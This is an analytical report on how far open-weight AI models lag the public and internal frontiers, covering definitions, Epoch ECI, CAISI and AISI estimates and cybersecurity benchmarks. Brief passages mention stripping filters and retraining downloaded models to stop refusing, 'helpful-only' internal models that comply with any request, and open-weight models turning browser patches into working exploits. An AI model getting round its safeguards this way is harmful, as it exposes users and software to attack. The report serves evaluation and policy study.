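# How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail the Internal and the Public Frontier

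## The open-weight, public and internal frontiers

In summer 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were using a better model than any the company sold to the general public. Anthropic disclosed this model, called "Model 2", in a risk report published on 14 August. The report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using the model heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (multi-step jobs that a model carries out largely unattended), and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company found it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5, previously its top model, for many internal tasks. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which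 describes the model and its tests, still named Claude Fable 5 as the company's most capable generally available model.

Several groups estimate how far freely downloadable AI models trail the best models that outsiders can use. The research organisation Epoch AI puts this gap at about four months for 2026. Treating that figure as the distance to the best AI in existence assumes that models like Model 2 either do not exist or are barely better than what is on sale. Readers therefore need to know which frontier an estimate uses before they interpret the number of months.

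*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, depends heavily on the gap between internal and public models. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its best models internally, mainly for AI research, before the public gets anything comparable.

### The terms

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whatever the licence. Its training data and code may stay secret, so many people avoid calling it "open source". A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can filter those requests, change the model or withdraw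 it, but has no such control over copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

The public frontier is the most capable model that the general public can use on a given date, whether through an app, an API or downloaded weights. Another company's model can replace it within a week. An open-weight model could be the public frontier, but none of the recent contenders is open-weight. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November 2026 as closed.

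The internal frontier is the most capable model, released or not, that any developer is using inside the company on a given date. Staff can always use their own company's public product, so the internal frontier is never below the best model that any developer sells. The internal and public frontiers are equal when no developer is holding back a better model. An internal frontier therefore always exists, and the dispute is over how far it is above the public one.

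The evidence on how far internal models lead public ones is mostly testimony, with little measurement. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who told her that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She doesn't name the sources or give a score to support "far more powerful". Model 2 is stronger evidence because Anthropic itself described it and compared it with a model that outsiders know.

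Comparisons of that kind rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so two models can take the same test. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to full marks. To get around this, Epoch AI estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The distance between two models can then be measured in two ways. The score gap is the difference in points between them on the same date, and the lag is the time between one model reaching a score and the other reaching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 ECI points since January 2026.

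### What counts as the internal frontier

The definition has two working parts, "using" and "most capable", and awkward cases put pressure on both.

During training, developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, each of which can be run as a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, where a system is performing tasks and generating value, from development, where tools are "built but not yet operational". By that standard, a checkpoint that engineers only train and test does not count as deployed, but it does once staff give it work, which may happen well before training ends. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training, and more staff adopted them over time. If such snapshots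 count, the lag starts on an earlier but less definite date, because an early snapshot is usually weaker than the finished model and may have only a few users. The day a company opens a model to wide internal use is a better marker. Mythos Preview, the Claude model of April 2026, had such a day, which came after Anthropic held a 24-hour window of stress tests on the model's behaviour.

A finished model that staff use every day clearly counts as an internal model, even if the developer regards it as an experiment. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of these. Calling a model exploratory doesn't change what it can do or who benefits from it. But daily use alone does not put a model at the frontier. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on Google's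 proprietary data that only Google's engineers can use. It may be excellent on Google's own code and ordinary elsewhere. Anthropic's August report also mentions a "Model 1", which was not meant for wide use anywhere. Even if every employee had used it, the frontier would have stayed roughly where it was, because Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models.

Restricted release means that only selected outside organisations can use a model. In March 2026, after a data leak revealed the model that became Mythos Preview, Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were trying it, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. The company called it the most capable model it had built. Such a model counts towards the internal frontier if the developer's staff also use it, but it does not count towards the public frontier. The release delay is the time between a company reaching a capability level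 internally and the public having access to it. Treating a restricted release as public would make this delay look shorter, even though ordinary users would still lack access. Restricted release has since become a standing arrangement. Claude Mythos 5.2, of November 2026, is open to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes and to some enterprise customers, at the same price as the generally available version, according to TecAdmin.

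Specialised research systems are harder to rank, because "most capable" has no single meaning for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had an unreleased model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The internal frontier was clearly ahead in competition mathematics, but that does not show that the same model was better at drafting a contract or repairing a web page. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, with help from an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that the communities around Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified it. The result is remarkable, but it is also evidence only about mathematics.

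How far ahead Model 2 appears depends on the measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview distinguishes the company's own version of the ECI from Epoch's public leaderboard, so scores from the two should not be compared. On Anthropic's version, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), converts to about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 a full set of general skills, and that it is several releases ahead for internal purposes.

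The guess about skills is plausible, but the claim of "several releases" goes further than the evidence. It rests on Anthropic's remark that the step up was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which puts an upper limit on the size of the step but no lower limit. The research test also produced an odd result, with the older Mythos PreviewScoring 54.8% and beating Mythos 5. A specialised system should count at the frontier of its own field, and at the general frontier only if it leads on a general measure. Anyone who states a lag should therefore also state the field. Epoch already reports a longer lag for open-weight models in cybersecurity than overall.

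Developers sometimes use the same model internally that they release to the public, but under different conditions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers use for research and which comply with any request. Employees may also give a model privileges that customers' chatbots lack, such as access to the company's code or the ability to launch a training run. These differences don't create a new model, but they can change which capabilities the public can use. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that Fable 5's classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. This makes the public frontier in cybersecurity lower than Fable 5's general scores suggest.

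Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. In a field where closed models are filtered, an open-weight model may therefore match what the public can get from them but still be far behind what they can do unfiltered. A lag reported for such a field needs a note on which of these two levels it is measured against.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that extra computation when a model is running, as well as during training, can greatly increase its effective capabilities. A developer could run a public model for far longer than usual, or run many copies on one problem, and get results that no customer sees. If customers can buy the same setting, even at a high price, the capability is public. Otherwise, the boosted system belongs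 to the internal frontier and sets a separate level that open-weight models have yet to reach. A fair comparison holds the computing budget fixed or states what it is.

A company may keep a large model internal and sell a smaller one distilled from it, that is, trained on the stronger model's outputs, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. The large model counts toward the internal frontier if staff use it, and generating training data for the small one is a use. An open-weight model might match the small model within weeks of its launch, and anyone who looked only at products would conclude that the gap had almost closed, although nobody outside the company had yet matched the large one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to generate training data, but it does not link those data to any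 product. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal models belong to the same family as their public ones, including distilled versions.

### Internal deployment and unreleased models

Researchers disagree about what to call these systems, and the measured lag depends on who is right.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Its definition draws on the International AI Safety Report, which separates use by a system's developer from deployment to the public or to private customers. Kwon and Casper also require exclusivity, and Meta's safety framework limits the term to models that only Meta's personnel can use. Pistillo cites a looser definition from Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which allows for a few outside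 experts to whom the company has given access. These researchers care about the distinction because outsiders can see less of what is deployed internally. Users complain about a product on the market, and researchers and journalists examine it, but none of this happens with a system used only inside the company, and a regulator may not know that it exists.

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the work it does rather than by whether the developer has exclusive use of it. The model must do "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or operations: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They argue that the danger lies in this work. If Claude rewrites the code that will train the next Claude, outsiders have the same reason to ask who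 checks its changes whether or not the same Claude is also on sale. Under the older definition, a model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day it launched, even if it went on doing that work. They propose a separate name, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. They grant that these bring a problem of their own, because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced of them can do.

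Each definition suits the purpose it was written for, but measuring a lag requires one that still counts a model after its release. Suppose a company's staff start using a model in January, selected customers get it in March and everyone gets it in June. Under the exclusivity definition, the model counts as internally deployed for only two months, although staff still use it after March and it has become no weaker. A frontier based on this definition would fall every time a company released a model, and on some days it would be below the public frontier, so it can't be a measure of the best AI in use. Under the task-based definition, the model counts as internally deployed from January onwards.

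So a measure of lag needs the broader definition, which counts any use inside the company regardless of what happens outside. It does not need the list of privileged tasks, because a model that only the legal department used would still have the capability, and the lag would start then. Charnock and colleagues expect unreleased models to do privileged work nearly always, so the two definitions should seldom give different results. The term "unreleased model" is still useful, because only a model that the public cannot use can lift the internal frontier above the public one. Charnock and colleagues also apply the term to restricted releases when access is close to exclusive. For a measure of lag, it is better to keep those separate, since the first outside customer may get access months before the first ordinary user.

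### Who is ahead, and what anyone can download

People use the lag of open-weight models to answer two easily confused questions: which developer is ahead and by how much, and what anyone with enough hardware can download today. The lag has to be timed differently for each question.

The developer lag is the time between two developers reaching the same capability level inside their own companies. An access lag ends only when a model at that level has weights that anyone can download. The public lag and the internal lag are both access lags, but they have different starting points. The public lag starts when a closed model at that level goes on public sale, and the internal lag starts when any developer first has such a model in use. Suppose Company A has a model at some level in use on 1 January and sells it from 1 April. Company B, which publishes its weights, reaches that level internally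 on 1 June and releases its model on 1 August. The developer lag is then five months, the public lag four months and the internal lag seven months.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer lag | 1 January: A's staff use the model | 1 June: B's staff use theirs | 5 months |
| Public lag | 1 April: A sells the model | 1 August: B publishes weights | 4 months |
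| Internal lag | 1 January: A's staff use the model | 1 August: B publishes weights | 7 months |

The public lag equals the developer lag, plus the time B waits before publishing, minus the time A waits before selling, which gives 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 months. It is therefore a poor measure of who is ahead. If B had published on the day it reached the level, the public lag would have fallen to two months, but B's researchers would still have been five months behind. If A had waited until August to sell, the public lag would have been zero.

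The answers to the two questions can also differ in other ways. A developer that publishes some weights may keep its best model closed. Alibaba, known for its downloadable Qwen models, sells Qwen4-Max of November 2026 only through an API, so anyone who judged the company by its downloadable models could underrate it. A developer in the lead could publish its weights, which would immediately eliminate the access lag but not advance its rivals' own research. Theft would do roughly the reverse, because a successful thief would gain on the leader while nobody else could download anything new. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign rival that wanted to be at the leading edge, not just a fast follower, would have to steal internal models instead of waiting months for the public release.

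The developer lag is the relevant figure for someone concerned with a race between companies or states, especially with developers whose models speed up the building of the next ones, while the access lag is relevant for someone who has to defend ordinary software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. The risk to Firefox users depended on which models anyone could download at the time, regardless of Z.ai's position in the race.

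## How lag behind public models is measured

The public lag is hard to measure because benchmarks become less useful over time, few of them cover every model, and scores are noisy. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and much of that spread comes from which benchmarks are used and how the lag is counted.

### Epoch's day-by-day comparison

The four-month figure comes from a calculation Epoch AI published in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available by then, and finds the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that model. The number of days between the two dates is that day's lag, and the four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

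"Not significantly better" needs a rule, because an ECI score is an estimate. Epoch uses the bootstrap, a standard way to find out how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score. Repeating this many times produces many slightly different league tables. If the open-weight model beats an older leader in at least 5% of the tables, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. Written as a formula, the lag on day *t* is

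*t* − max { *d* : P(best open-weight model on day *t* beats the leader on day *d*) ≥ 0.05 }

where P is the share of resampled tables in which the open-weight model wins.

Epoch always compares two models' scores within the same resampled table. It gives Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8). The intervals overlap, but that alone does not show that the two models could be level. Most intervals for recent models stretch much further up than down, which suggests that resampling moves many models' scores in the same direction at once. Comparing scores within one table cancels that shared movement and leaves only the uncertainty about which model is ahead.

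The 5% rule favors open-weight models, because one that loses to an older leader in 94 of 100 tables still counts as having caught up with it. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Noisier scores also shorten the measured lag under the 5% rule, because noise gives the weaker model more lucky wins. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag the data allow than to a best guess.

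Under the stricter rule, for example, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 points, above GPT-5 (150.0, released 7 August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, released 18 November 2025). The closed frontier had therefore passed K2.6's level 153 days before K2.6 came out.

From then on, the lag grew by a day every day. If no better open-weight model arrived by 28 May, it had reached 191 days, or more than six months, although K2.6 was as capable as before. The lag climbs slowly over time and drops at each important open-weight release. Epoch's daily average includes both the climbs and the drops, while a lag quoted for a model's launch day is measured at a low point and will usually be shorter.

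### From points to months

Epoch's average score gap is 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), and measuring it doesn't require a rule for when an open model has caught up. Dividing the gap by the frontier's rate of improvement converts it to time. At about 15 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the recent pace, the gap is 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months, with an interval of roughly 5.6 to 8.8 months.

That is close to the six months given by the stricter rule. Both figures use the same scores, so their agreement can't confirm that the scores are right. But it suggests that the headline figure is short largely because of the 5% rule, and that six months is the better central estimate from Epoch's data.

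Converting a gap in points into a lag in time depends heavily on how fast models are assumed to improve. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days apart. At that pace, an open-weight model 8 points behind would trail by more than eight months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Its method note gives the figure as 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the score gap as 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch described the 2026 gap as slightly larger, but the newer estimate of four months lies well inside the older interval, so the two results do not establish that the lag has grown. The methods also differ, because the older one averaged over score levels instead of days. At each level, Epoch measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones.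 Like the newer method, the older one allowed near misses. It counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

An average over almost three years also hides large swings in the lag. Epoch estimates that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the public lag was zero for part of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

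The two score gaps also can't be subtracted from each other, because the size of a point changed between the editions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were nearly six points apart in October 2025, but less than three points apart in the May 2026 table, after Epoch had refitted the index.

Missing scores can also distort the measured gap. Epoch warned in October that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough results for a score. It expected these models to score higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In the 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below R1's 142.2, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, scores 145.8. The May 2026 table also lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, an important open-weight model released that April, without a score.

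### Clocks on separate benchmarks

Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately. The analyst sets thresholds on a benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on various benchmarks on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, and each of those counts as one measurement of 4.3 months.

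This method has produced about 110 measurements across 17 benchmarks, running to spring 2026. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. In both sets, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the shared trend is some evidence that the growth is real.

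A single open-weight model can stop several clocks that started at different times. Suppose Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass 150 points on the ECI. The clock at 150 would have run for 256 days, since GPT-5's launch, and the clock at 151 for 153 days, since Gemini 3 Pro's launch. The clock method counts both gaps, whereas a comparison based on K2.6's own score counts only the shorter one. For the same reason, the count includes a ten-month gap for the earlier Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

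The method assumes that every benchmark has scores for every important model, which is rarely true. If a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, the analysts discard that threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled it in several cases, always to include a measurement. They also acknowledge a winner's curse, in that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky run and lengthens the measured lag. Some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves.

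*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to measuring all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its era. The ECI avoids the crudest form of this mistake, and so do separate clocks, since each clock compares models on one test while that test can still tell them apart. But with either method, a month of lag in 2023 is not equivalent to a month in 2026, because being four months behind on exam questions is a different handicap from being four months behind on long programming jobs.

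### Why private tests give a longer lag

Once benchmark questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do more of this adjusting than closed companies do, and it lists open-weight models' weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason its estimate of the lag may be too low.

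The clearest single case is DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested it in April 2026 and found it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick them for their results.

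| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
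| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined results like these using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, model *i* has ability θᵢ, task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

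CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, and raises the success rate to about 93%. A single score per model hides large differences between fields. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics and well behind it in cybersecurity, so the eight-month lag is not accurate for either field.

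Poor hosting could also explain a longer lag on private tests. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often avoid the developer's servers and use other companies that host the open-weight model. If those companies set the model up badly, its score drops. This is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's lag, because CAISI ran the model itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and, as a check, reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

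The effect of keeping a benchmark private is hard to separate from the effect of what it tests. All three reasoning benchmarks in the 17-benchmark count are private, so a weakness in reasoning would produce the same pattern as tuning to public tests. V4 Pro also fell behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws its challenges from a university's cybersecurity platform. The common factor in the bad results may be that DeepSeek had not chosen those tests for its own report.

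Leaks can also favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the ARC tests have passed through closed companies' APIs. If this raised the closed models' scores, the private lag of 8 to 10 months is somewhat too long. Even so, eight months is a safer guide than four to how an open-weight model will handle work that its developer did not prepare it for. The 17-benchmark analysis speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, since large closed companies get more feedback from business customers.

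### Estimates for cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The institute ran two kinds of test on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

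The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", copies a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cybersecurity frontier even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months combines the results from the narrow tasks and the ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

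AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag has narrowed. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other evaluators have found similar lags. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was released in June, so it trailed by about four months in cybersecurity and six overall. CAISI's full assessment still rated it significantly below the strongest closed US models on cyber work. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on Epoch's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the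 index, and matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier.

There is no firm basis yet for saying that open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch's figures seem to show this, but the difference is less clear because its overall lag is four months under the generous rule and six under the strict one, and its overall and cybersecurity estimates are dated almost five months apart. CAISI's figures show the reverse for GLM-5.2.

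The amount of computation a test allows can matter more than the lag itself. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that put open-weight models 5.7 months behind. Lyptus measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model 5.7 months behind manages tasks half as long.

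When Lyptus also raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens (the small pieces of text in which a model reads and writes) to ten million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the measured rate of doubling, that equals about ten months of progress. Because models also differ in price, the lag depends on whether they are compared with equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of money. One of AISI's long range runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed sum could give an open-weight model far more attempts, which would shorten the lag wherever extra attempts help.

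### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures are backward-looking estimates of how long ago the best closed models matched today's best open-weight model. People who have to prepare usually want the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. AISI, for example, describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed systems.

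The 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are both the forward-looking lag for September 2024 and the backward-looking lag for January 2025. Nobody could measure the forward-looking lag until DeepSeek-R1 was released.

Dating each gap to the closed model's launch and plotting the lag up to the present would produce a false decline. A gap's length is known only once an open-weight model has caught up, so for closed models launched three months ago, the average would include only gaps shorter than three months and leave out those still open. It would therefore shrink towards zero near today's date even if nothing had changed. Dating each gap to the open-weight release avoids this bias, but it compares open-weight models with closed models that are already several months old.

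The backward-looking lag is roughly the score gap divided by the rate at which the closed frontier has improved. The forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the rate at which open-weight models will improve, so the two lags differ when these rates differ. If the gap is 8 points and the closed frontier has gained 15 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.4 months. Open-weight models will need 8 months to reach today's frontier if they gain 12 points a year, but fewer than 5 months if they gain 20.

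A sudden jump by closed models has the same effect as slower progress by open ones. AISI saw some of its largest recorded jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before then, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps. A defender who expects a model like Mythos Preview to be available for download in 4 to 7 months is assuming that open-weight models will repeat the jumps at the usual pace.

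Press reports often miss this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, describes Epoch's cyber result as a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Barry's figure measures how long ago the public frontier first reached GLM-5.3's level. It does not measure how long open-weight models will take to match Opus 5.5, which can't be known until one does.

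### The newest estimates

The most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, is also among the shortest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis keeps on one scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1 after a lag of 64 days. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

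Raschka's list of earlier launches shows how much the figure moves from one model to the next.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 matches the 4.3 months from the threshold clocks, although the two methods use different tests. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026, and its lag was about three months longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. An estimate for "open-weight models" in late 2026 therefore mostly describes the best Chinese model.

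Launch-day lags make open-weight models look close, for the reason Kimi K2.6 illustrated. Raschka's method also doesn't account for noise in the scores, and a small change in a score can match an open model to a different closed model, shifting the measured lag by weeks or months. His figure of 93 days is a fair reading of that index on that date, but it is weak evidence that the lag has shortened since Epoch's study in May, because the index, the counting rule and the models have all changed.

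Other recent figures are longer or less certain. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The same month, a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier. Tom's Hardware later gave Mozilla's range as three to six months and suggested that the lag could grow to nine as Chinese companies lose access to advanced chips and find distillation harder. No benchmark has yet shown a nine-month lag.

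Tom's Hardware also cites Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. On the Progress Index, they score 368 and 337. The first gap looks enormous and the second modest, but neither means much until it is converted into time or success on particular tasks. Artificial Analysis had also just changed the method of its main index, and Chinese models happened to do slightly worse on the added tests.

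The date of the open-weight model can also be uncertain. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced the model but held back its weights while it finished safety work. The delay lengthens the public lag without putting Z.ai further behind as a developer.

### Which closed models the estimates include

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. First, open-weight models perform worse on private tests. Second, a model needs enough public benchmark results to get an ECI score, and Epoch writes that "Leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models", for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. For example, its table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated 8 May 2026, as "Unreleased" with no ECI score, so the model is not included in the average. Raschka similarly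 cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Adding a stronger closed model to one of these studies would not necessarily lengthen the lag, because a backward-looking lag depends on when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level. Suppose a restricted release had scored 165 on the ECI on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The score gap would have widened, but K2.6 would still have been five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its level in November. A restricted or internal model changes the result only if it reached that level before any public model did, which is how release delay affects the measured lag.

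A restricted release can appear in a study's data without affecting its estimate. AISI has tested Mythos Preview, but the closed models used in its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag were all publicly available.

| Estimate | Lag | Closed models included | Restricted releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months (3.5 in the method note) | Models with an ECI score | Only with a score |
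| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule | Models with enough public benchmark results for an ECI score | Only with a score |
| Threshold clocks on 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Models offered only through an API, where the benchmark has tested them | No separate rule |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months | Publicly released US models | Excluded |
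| CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | Closest matches: GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | None among the matches |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Closest matches: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Mythos Preview tested, but not a match |
| Lyptus Research, cybersecurity, 2026, in The Decoder | 5.7 months | Closed models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | None named |
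| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | The closed frontier on Epoch's Cyber ECI | Not specified in Epoch's summary |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | Publicly available closed models | Excluded |

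## What release delay adds to the lag

The published estimates all measure the public lag. The internal lag is the public lag plus the release delay, provided all the dates refer to the same level of capability.

### The relation between the two lags

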